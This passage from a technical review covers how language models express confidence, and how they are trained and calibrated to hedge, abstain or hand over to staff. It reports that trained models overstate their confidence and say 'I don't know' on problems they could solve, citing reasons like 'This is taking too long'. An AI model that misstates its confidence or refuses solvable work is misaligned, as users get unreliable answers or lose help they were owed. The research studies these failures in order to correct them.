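Researchers noticed the mismatch between wording and accuracy before chatbots were widely used. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot on trivia questions. Human annotators marked whether each reply admitted ignorance, expressed doubt or sounded confident, and whether it was correct. BlenderBot got under 5% of the questions right but answered 29% of them confidently. Only 14% of those confident answers were correct.

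Mielke and colleagues' remedy separated estimating confidence from wording the answer. A small program called the calibrator used BlenderBot's internal activations to predict the chance that its answer was right. A second version of the chatbot then rewrote the answer at the matching level of confidence, using control tokens that set the tone but were meant to leave the content unchanged. For example, when the predicted chance was low, "Los Angeles" became "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." The researchers report that this greatly improved the match between wording and accuracy. The method did not add to BlenderBot's knowledge and was not intended to.

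Larger models were far more accurate, but they still rarely hedged. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families in 2023. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such an expression, the share rose to 65%.

Across all prompts other than the plain one, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. A phrase such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of answers and a hedge in 14%, although the researchers counted more distinct hedges (105) than confident phrases (76). The wording gave some indication of accuracy, since 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong, compared with 68% of those with hedges.

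Both experiments compared wording with the truth. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) instead compares wording with the model's own confidence. Faithful calibration means that these two match, and a model can fail at it even when its answer is correct. A model that would give a different answer half the time should hedge, whichever answer it gives.

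To score a response, they split it into its n separate claims. Each claim has a decisiveness d, the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, and a confidence c, which comes from agreement with 20 further answers to the same question. The score is 1 minus the average gap:

faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) / n

Suppose 13 of 20 further answers support the refund and seven contradict it, so c is 65%. "Yes, we refund the delivery fee" has a decisiveness near 100% and scores 0.65. People rate the decisiveness of "I think" at 63%, so "I think we refund the delivery fee" scores 0.98. The measure also penalises needless caveats. If the system gives the same Sunday opening hours every time, hedging them lowers the score. But the measure doesn't penalise consistent mistakes, so a false claim stated without a hedge gets a perfect score if all 20 answers repeat it.

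A model that is confident about nearly everything could score well on this measure without ever hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore grouped the responses into ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. With this weighting, a model that always answers decisively scores about 0.5, because the gaps between its decisiveness and its confidence are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

The five GPT and Gemini models that Yona and colleagues tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt, because none of them hedged. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain helped some of them. The best result was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works, but the same model and instruction scored only 0.59 on real search queries. When asked to hedge, the models often hedged answers they were confident about and failed to hedge answers they were unsure of. Yona and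 colleagues excluded questions that a model declined to answer, up to 10% on average depending on the prompt, so models got no credit for abstaining.

### Whether a model's hedges have a stable meaning

These scores measure a model's hedges against what people take them to mean. If a model uses a word like "perhaps" in an unusual way but always for the same level of confidence, a developer could work out that level once and translate the word for users. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

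They define the marker internal confidence of a hedge as the model's average confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge on a given set of questions. If the hedge occurs in S sentences with confidences c₁ to c_S, then:

marker internal confidence = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_S) / S

As in Yona and colleagues' work, confidence in a sentence was measured by its agreement with 20 further responses. A Gemini model judged whether each response supported or contradicted the sentence. The models were prompted to hedge precisely, using at most one hedge per sentence. The analysis included only hedges that occurred at least ten times and treated the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

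The 11 question sets included PopQA and SimpleQA, which test recall of obscure facts, SciQ, which consists of science exam questions, and HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if a response contains made-up content. The sets also covered common misconceptions, grammar puzzles and the detection of false statements. The values for Qwen3-32B, an open model, illustrate the results across the sets.

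| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 66% | 58% | 67% | 96% |
| Likely | 63% | 57% | 66% | 96% |
| Might | 55% | 61% | 46% | 86% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 24% | 86% |

"Possibly" went with higher confidence on science questions than "probably" did on obscure facts. A developer who took "possibly" to mean 86% confidence after testing on SciQ would be 62 points too high on HaluEval. Within a single question set, "probably" and "likely" went with nearly the same confidence.

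The next table gives the main results for all 13 models. The first two columns show how far a hedge's average is from the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge, on the same question set and on a different one. "Drift" is the variation in a hedge's value between question sets, and "spread" is the variation among hedges within a set. Both are standard deviations divided by the mean. A useful vocabulary would have low drift and high spread. "Ranking" is a correlation that equals 1 if the hedges come in the same order on every set and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last column leaves out sentences without a hedge.

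| Model | Error, same set | Error, other set | Drift | Spread | Ranking | Ranking, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9 points | 13 points | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 15 points | 26 points | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
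| GPT-5 Mini | 11 points | 19 points | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14 points | 26 points | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 points | 20 points | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 points | 15 points | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
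| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 points | 21 points | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The error grew for every model when the questions changed. For most models, the confidence associated with a given hedge also varied at least as much between question sets as it did between hedges within one set. The newer Gemini models have the lowest errors, partly because their hedges barely differ in confidence. If every phrase goes with roughly the same high confidence, that confidence is easy to predict, but the choice of phrase conveys almost nothing.

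When Liu and Cohan removed sentences without a hedge, the correlation in the ranking column fell for 11 of the 13 models, and for GPT-5 it dropped from 0.83 to 0.33. This weakens the evidence that hedges keep the same order even if their values move, for example that "probably" always stands for more confidence than "possibly".

Suppose three hedges, ranked by a model's confidence, come in the order A, B, C on one question set and B, C, A on another. The correlation between the two orders is −0.5. Now add unhedged sentences, which rank first on both sets because the model is most confident there. The correlation rises to +0.4, although the order of the hedges hasn't changed. Much of the apparent stability in the results likewise came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Two models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a stable order even without the unhedged sentences, and the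 results don't explain why.

A shop could therefore learn something from whether its system hedged, but usually little from which hedge it used. The wording of a single sentence is even less reliable. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" about a handball player's birthplace, although all its further answers agreed with that sentence.

Part of the drift comes from the difficulty of the questions. For most of the models, a hedge's value tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.5 for nine of the 13. The values had no consistent relationship with faithful calibration as people would judge it, with correlations ranging from −0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash to +0.68 for the smallest Qwen model.

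Prompting did not make models distinguish more finely between hedges. Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. Earlier work had found that this prompt brought hedges closer to human usage. The spread among hedges shrank in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The models in the experiment gave short answers with little or no reasoning beforehand, and they hedged because the prompt told them to. The results might differ for spontaneous hedges in a long conversation.

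### Rewriting an answer to fit the estimate

If a model can't reliably choose its own hedges, a separate program can choose them, as Mielke and colleagues' calibrator did. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this idea that needs no change to the model.

The method represents confidence as a curve over all probabilities from 0% to 100%. The middle of the curve is the estimate, and the curve's width shows how much readers' interpretations would vary. The estimate can come from the answer's wording, token probabilities or agreement among samples. In the shop's case, the system generates 20 answers, and 13 say the fee is refundable. This gives a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, with parameters 13 and 7 and a mean of 13/20, or 65%.

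Next comes a correction based on past answers. The method fits two numbers, w and b, to a set of questions with known answers and uses them to turn the mean μ into a new mean μ′:

ln(μ′ / (1 − μ′)) = w · ln(μ / (1 − μ)) + b

Suppose that, in the shop's log, answers given 65% confidence were right only 55% of the time. The correction moves the curve's mean to 55% and leaves its concentration unchanged, which gives parameters of 11 and 9.

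The program then searches a list of hedges for phrases that readers would place near 55%. It picks the 30 with the closest means, then narrows these to the five whose whole curves are most similar. A language model rewrites the answer with these phrases as guidance. On Duan and colleagues' human scale, "I can't say for sure, but I think" is at 57%, so the customer might read "I can't say for sure, but I think we refund the delivery fee."

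Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three question sets: MMLU (multiple-choice exams), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA. They used 30% of each set for the correction and tested on the rest. The table shows how much the method reduced the calibration error of the wording on average, compared with the original answers.

| Source of the estimate | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
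|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the original answer | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among samples | 50% | 59% | 45% |

Agreement among samples worked best on all three sets, but it requires 20 answers for every question. Calibration error also fell by 12% to 62% whenever the correction came from one question set and was tested on another, so the correction may still help when a shop's customers start asking about something new.

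The list of hedges accounts for part of the gain. In one comparison, the rewriting model received the corrected curve but no list, and generated its own phrases. It preserved the content equally well, but its wording followed the estimate less closely and was less well calibrated. A plain instruction to hedge did worse than the full method on every measure.

In these tests, three small language models, rather than customers, rated how confident each answer sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked the models against human ratings, but the same models had also assigned the values in the list of hedges. The test therefore shows that the rewritten answers matched the models' own values, and the gain for human readers could be smaller. The method also can't make up for a confidence estimate that discriminates poorly between right and wrong answers.

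### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also set rules for when a model should express doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with avoiding mistakes and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec gave the rule about expressing uncertainty a fairly low rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists it as a guideline, along with the rule about asking clarifying questions when appropriate. Guidelines are the defaults that can be overridden most easily by the context of a conversation. The rules against lying and factual errors ranked one level higher.

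OpenAI doesn't assume that its models already follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests that measure how well models follow it.

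## Training models to state their confidence accurately

Rewriting adjusts a model's wording after it has answered, but developers can also train the model to state its confidence accurately. They have to change the training rewards to do this, because the usual ones favour guessing and a confident tone.

### Why ordinary training makes models sound sure

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a question has a checkable answer, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the shop's system has a 5% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Admitting doubt therefore never scores higher than guessing, a flaw many benchmarks share. The score also ignores stated confidence, so claiming 100% every time doesn't lower it.

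Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on a version of HotpotQA. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 50%). Its calibration error was 37 points, equal to its share of wrong answers, as one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is always near 100%. On six other question sets, training raised the calibration error from 40 to 46 points.

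No program can check the answers to open-ended requests, so developers use a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict which of two responses people would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models score confident responses higher. They made two copies of the same response and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. Chat models showed a similar bias on a set of common-sense questions. Versions with preference training gave mostly high confidence scores, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale.

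Reward models give low scores to hedged answers, as they do to answers with low stated confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier tests in which reward models scored plain statements above those with phrases of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the bias against hedging in five reward models, including the one at the top of a standard leaderboard. When they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some wrong answers, all five models scored those answers below plain wrong ones. When the right answer carried the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a chat model on such scores rewards it for dropping "I think" even when the hedge is warranted.

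Developers can correct the reward model directly. For each reward model, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers and for plain answers, used the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component from the activations. Afterwards, each reward model preferred plain answers on the questions it judged correctly and hedged answers on those it got wrong. Leng and colleagues instead retrained the reward model on examples in which high confidence is preferred for the better response and low confidence for the worse one. With Llama 3 8B, this cut the chat model's calibration error on school mathematics by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary preference training.

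Leng and colleagues also devised a correction that leaves the reward model as it is:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, m is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that states 90% confidence gains 0.32 if it scores 0.4 above average and loses 0.32 if it scores 0.4 below. Both methods use the reward model's score as a proxy for whether a response is true, so a persuasive wrong answer would still get a higher reward for stating high confidence.

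### A reward for being right and for being honest

With an answer key, a developer can compare confidence with the truth. In Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap is known as the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

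p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The table applies this to the delivery-fee answer, which has a 65% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
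|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| 65% | 0.88 | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.30 |

The incentive is weak near the best value. Overstating confidence by 15 points costs only about 0.02, while claiming certainty costs 0.12.

The reward needs both of its terms because, with the squared gap alone, a model could get the highest possible reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out this risk in earlier methods that trained only for calibration.

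The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence. It subtracts −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. But this penalty has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the one point for being right. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, a model that honestly states 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0. The squared gap avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

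RLCR still doesn't reward a model for declining to answer. If an answer has a 5% chance of being right and the model states 5% confidence, it receives an average reward of 0.0025, slightly more than the zero it would get for declining. The model therefore learns to answer with low confidence, and the developer has to decide what to do with low-confidence answers.

### What the squared-error reward achieved

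To create training questions that a model could not always answer, Damani and colleagues took HotpotQA questions, which each come with two relevant paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these questions, then tested it on new ones and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size only to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

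| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 40% | 54% | 53 points | 53% | 54% | 40 points |
| Correctness reward | 63% | 50% | 37 points | 54% | 50% | 46 points |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63% | 66% | 7 points | 54% | 58% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62% | 69% | 3 points | 56% | 68% | 21 points |

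RLCR barely reduced accuracy and did slightly better than the second model, which also roughly doubles the computation. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, the calibration error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the correctness reward, both with about 73% accuracy. The second model matched RLCR on calibration in that run and was better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 78% compared with 67%.

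The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3 to 9 points, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model trained with the correctness reward to write the same analysis lowered its error only from 37 to 34 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, and a shop that needs quick replies could omit the analysis.

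ConfTuner, a 2025 method by Yibo Li and colleagues, also uses a squared-error penalty, which Cacioli describes as a fine-tuning objective.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Before training a model to abstain, a developer might try telling it the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p). This is above 0 only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer only above that threshold, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100.

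Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave these rules to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties from 1 to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although between 6% and 36% of answers were wrong. A model that gets 6% of answers wrong under a penalty of 100 loses about five points per question on average, whereas a model that never answered would score zero. Abstention also stayed near zero on school mathematics. The penalties had more effect on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

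Newer models behave much the same. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. Neither the models' abstention rates nor their stated confidence changed much with the penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The researchers then discarded every answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but their confidence was so far above their accuracy that none reached the zero they would have scored by always abstaining.

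There is evidence that a model can use its confidence when the instruction is more direct. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's confidence predicted whether it would abstain. When the prompt gave no threshold, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt stated a threshold, the model abstained more often as that threshold rose. In the penalty tests, each model had to work out the threshold from the points, which may explain part of the difference in results.

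Mohamadi and colleagues' remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, rewards the model during training with the same points. They first trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

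They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties on competition mathematics. The table shows the results on 2,538 problems.

| Penalty | Ideal threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
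| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removes almost half the wrong answers and loses only one right answer in 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses 19 right answers to avoid between two and three wrong ones, which makes sense only if a mistake does that much harm. If the shop handed every "I don't know" to a human, most of those extra handovers would be unnecessary.

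Models sometimes answer "I don't know" when they could have solved the problem. On some puzzles, the version with no penalty was right at least 85% of the time, while the version with a penalty of 10 abstained in most or all of its attempts. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on these puzzles. In 59% of them, the model gave time or effort as a reason, with remarks such as "This is taking too long", and in 23% it wrote that the problem was too hard.

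They also compared Reinforced Hesitation with RLCR, which they trained on the same mathematics problems and combined with the ideal threshold for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, the two methods performed almost equally. At a penalty of 10, RLCR got 43% right and 2.6% wrong, while Reinforced Hesitation got 63% right and 2.8% wrong. This is probably because the threshold at that penalty, 91%, requires accurate confidence near the top of the scale, and RLCR's confidence in many of its right answers was just below the threshold.

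RLCR is more flexible, however, because a shop can change its threshold whenever the cost of a mistake changes, while Reinforced Hesitation requires a new training run. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by training one model on all the penalties and stating the current penalty in the prompt. That model's abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately on each penalty.

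### Training towards a listener or the model's own doubts

A model can also learn from how confident its answers sound. In LACIE, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues introduced in 2024, one model plays the speaker and another plays a listener who accepts or rejects its answers. Damani and colleagues describe the speaker's reward as depending on how confident the listener judges it to be. This trains the wording itself, so it suits hedges better than a reward for percentages does, but it relies on the simulated listener judging confidence as customers would.

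*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on faithful calibration, the match between a model's stated and internal confidence. The model writes several responses to a question, with a confidence figure for each sentence. Its internal confidence in a sentence is estimated from how well that sentence agrees with other sampled responses, and the reward favours stated figures close to this estimate. The reward also covers correctness, format and calibration against the truth.

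The new element is a test of self-knowledge, which the researchers call metacognitive feedback. The model predicts what share of its figures are faithful, and the training compares this prediction, F, with the actual share, G:

Z = 1 − (F − G)²

This kind of training reinforces a response according to how much better it scores than the other responses to the same question. If a response is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of its lead that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model's prediction is more accurate. A model that predicts 50% when the actual share is 80% gets a Z of 0.91, so its factor is 1.91, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Because these factors are so close, part of the benefit may come from giving faithfulness more weight rather than from rewarding accurate predictions.

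The feedback had a large benefit for one of the two main models. Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions about obscure facts from PopQA and tested them on ten question sets, scoring faithfulness from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.54 before training, 0.51 after the same training without the feedback and 0.83 with it. Without the feedback, it improved on PopQA but got much worse on several other sets. Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.60 to 0.77 without the feedback and 0.84 with it. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. Neither trained model lost accuracy. As with Yona and colleagues' measure, a mistake that a model makes consistently can still get a high score.

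### Training that left confidence at the ceiling

Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidence that matched how often its repeated answers to a question were right. He registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he drew ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were right, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model on its most frequent answer and the target confidence, using only the 1,107 questions where that answer was right to avoid teaching it false answers.

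Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 55% to 51% and its accuracy from 57% to 50%. The model still gave near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. Cacioli's plan was to stop at that point. The filter caused the failure by removing almost every example with a low target. Nearly all the remaining examples had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them well by always giving 95%.

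In an unplanned follow-up, he used all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 77%, compared with 70% from the model's token probabilities. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model nearly always gave one of two confidence values. It gave 95% on about half the questions, where it was right 77% of the time, and 5% on nearly all the others, where it was right 22% of the time. A shop could use these values to sort conversations, but they were too inaccurate to show customers. Accuracy again fell by more than seven points.

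Reinforcement learning has a similar difficulty, because a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of values a model states before training the confidence prior. Their reasoning models rarely stated less than 50% at that point. They prove that how often a model states a value limits the training signal for that value. If a model states 95% in 99 of 100 responses, the signal to move away from 95% is tiny, however wrong that figure is.

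Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and its own outcome, 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 matches the success rate of 60%. The researchers then draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, since 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0% or 100%. The model learns only the confidence figure from wrong responses, not the reasoning. This addresses the worry that led Cacioli to filter his data, while keeping the low targets.

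CalibSFT was tested with RLCR and four other confidence rewards on Qwen3-8B. The training questions were all mathematics, and the other subjects tested were mainly general knowledge and reading.

| Reward | Calibration error, mathematics | With CalibSFT | Calibration error, other subjects | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 14 points | 9 points | 31 points | 18 points |
| ReDoubt | 17 points | 14 points | 24 points | 19 points |
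| CoCA | 20 points | 19 points | 24 points | 19 points |
| DCPO | 12 points | 10 points | 32 points | 17 points |
| C3RL | 28 points | 14 points | 48 points | 17 points |

Discrimination improved in every case too, and average accuracy rose slightly. These results also weaken the case against using RLCR alone. Its AUROC stayed flat during the training run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, but its average over eight mathematics tests was 82%, compared with 72% for the untrained model. CalibSFT raised the average to 86%. A version that used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of percentages reached 80%, so a shop that prefers fixed labels would lose some discrimination.

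### Transfer to new subjects

Customers ask about things no training set covers, so a shop needs a model whose confidence stays accurate on unfamiliar questions. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR's calibration error was 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on and 21 points on other kinds. Its confidence was also less consistent on new subjects. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. CalibSFT narrowed the gap between familiar and new subjects, but errors of 17 to 19 points remained.

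Fine-tuning alone seems to transfer worst. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the calibration error on new subjects from 47 to 25 points, but AUROC fell from 66% to 61%. Cacioli's trivia-trained model improved its AUROC on the MMLU exams from 54% to 62%. Its accuracy also rose from 54% to 77%, but the training had changed the format of its answers, and the scoring program couldn't read most of the control model's answers. The gain in accuracy may therefore be due as much to formatting as to better answers.

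Liu and colleagues report the best transfer. Their models scored at least 0.80 on average whether they trained on obscure facts, mathematics problems, unanswerable questions or the detection of made-up content. Faithfulness may transfer more easily than calibration, because a model can learn to report how consistent its answers are without knowing how often consistent answers are right in a new subject.

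These studies measured confidence on questions with a definite answer, mostly in a single turn. Wang, Zhou and colleagues caution that confidence and abstention may work differently in dialogue, where it is less clear whether a reply is correct. The squared-error reward requires each reply to be marked correct or incorrect, because it compares the stated confidence with a 1 or a 0. A shop that wanted to train on its own conversations would first have to determine which of thousands of past replies were correct.

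## The rule for deciding when to hand over

The right confidence threshold for the shop depends on what a handover costs and how much harm a wrong answer does, neither of which a confidence estimate measures.

### A threshold from two costs

Let p be the probability that the system's answer is right, c the cost of a handover and w the cost of a wrong answer. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs (1 − p)w on average, and handing over costs c. The system should hand over when

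c < (1 − p)w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w

Suppose a handover costs the shop 5 in staff time and a wrong answer costs 20 in refunds and complaints. The threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. At 65% confidence, the delivery-fee answer would cost 7 on average, so the system should hand over. At 80% confidence, an answer would cost only 4, so the system should give it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. The threshold for abstention in the penalty experiments, λ/(1 + λ), follows from the same rule with c = 1 and w = 1 + λ.

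This calculation assumes that staff are always right. If they are right with probability q, a handover costs c + (1 − q)w and the threshold becomes q − c/w. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one, but it applies equally to handovers to a person. If staff are right 90% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.9 − 0.25, or 65%. Handing over the delivery-fee question then costs 5 + 2 = 7, the same as answering it.

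Now suppose that staff are always right, but the system overstates its confidence by 10 points. It reports 75% when its true chance of being right is 65%, so a threshold of 75% works like one of 65%. The system keeps every case with a true chance between 65% and 75%, and the shop loses up to 2 on each. A threshold of 65% had the lowest expected cost when staff were fallible, but it is too low here. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias, whether it is overconfidence or underconfidence.

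A wrong estimate does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold, as when the system is 95% confident in a wrong answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. A shop therefore needs accurate estimates mainly around its threshold.

The rule dates back to Chow (1957), who assigned costs to errors, rejections and correct readings in character-reading machines, so that a machine could decline to classify a character. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) also credit a 1970 paper by Chow in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, and the rejection threshold is now known as Chow's rule. They warn that the rule is unsuitable when confidence scores are only estimates, as they are in any language model. They prefer to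 set the threshold from the costs and the error rates measured on labelled data.

The shop can do this by trying different thresholds on past conversations and adding up the costs. On the ten invented cases from the first section, assuming staff are always right, a threshold of 75% would cost 40, from four handovers at 5 each and one wrong answer at 20. Thresholds of 62% and 91% would each cost 35. Ten cases are far too few to choose between them, but several thousand logged conversations could be enough.

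The shop may also want several thresholds. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs 6, the threshold for that question is 17%. If cancelling the wrong order costs 100, the threshold for cancellations is 95%. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that separate thresholds also help when confidence is more accurate for some kinds of cases than others, although setting them takes more data. The cost of a handover can change from minute to minute, so Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the threshold depend on how many cases are already waiting for an expert.

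### Comparing the system with the person

Using 90% for staff accuracy assumes that staff are equally good at everything. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should make the diagnosis even though its confidence is low. The paper's alternative, called learning to defer, trains the model to minimise the errors of the model and the person together.

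In its simplest form, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, analyse, the loss is

L = average of [(1 − r) · e₁ + r · e₂]

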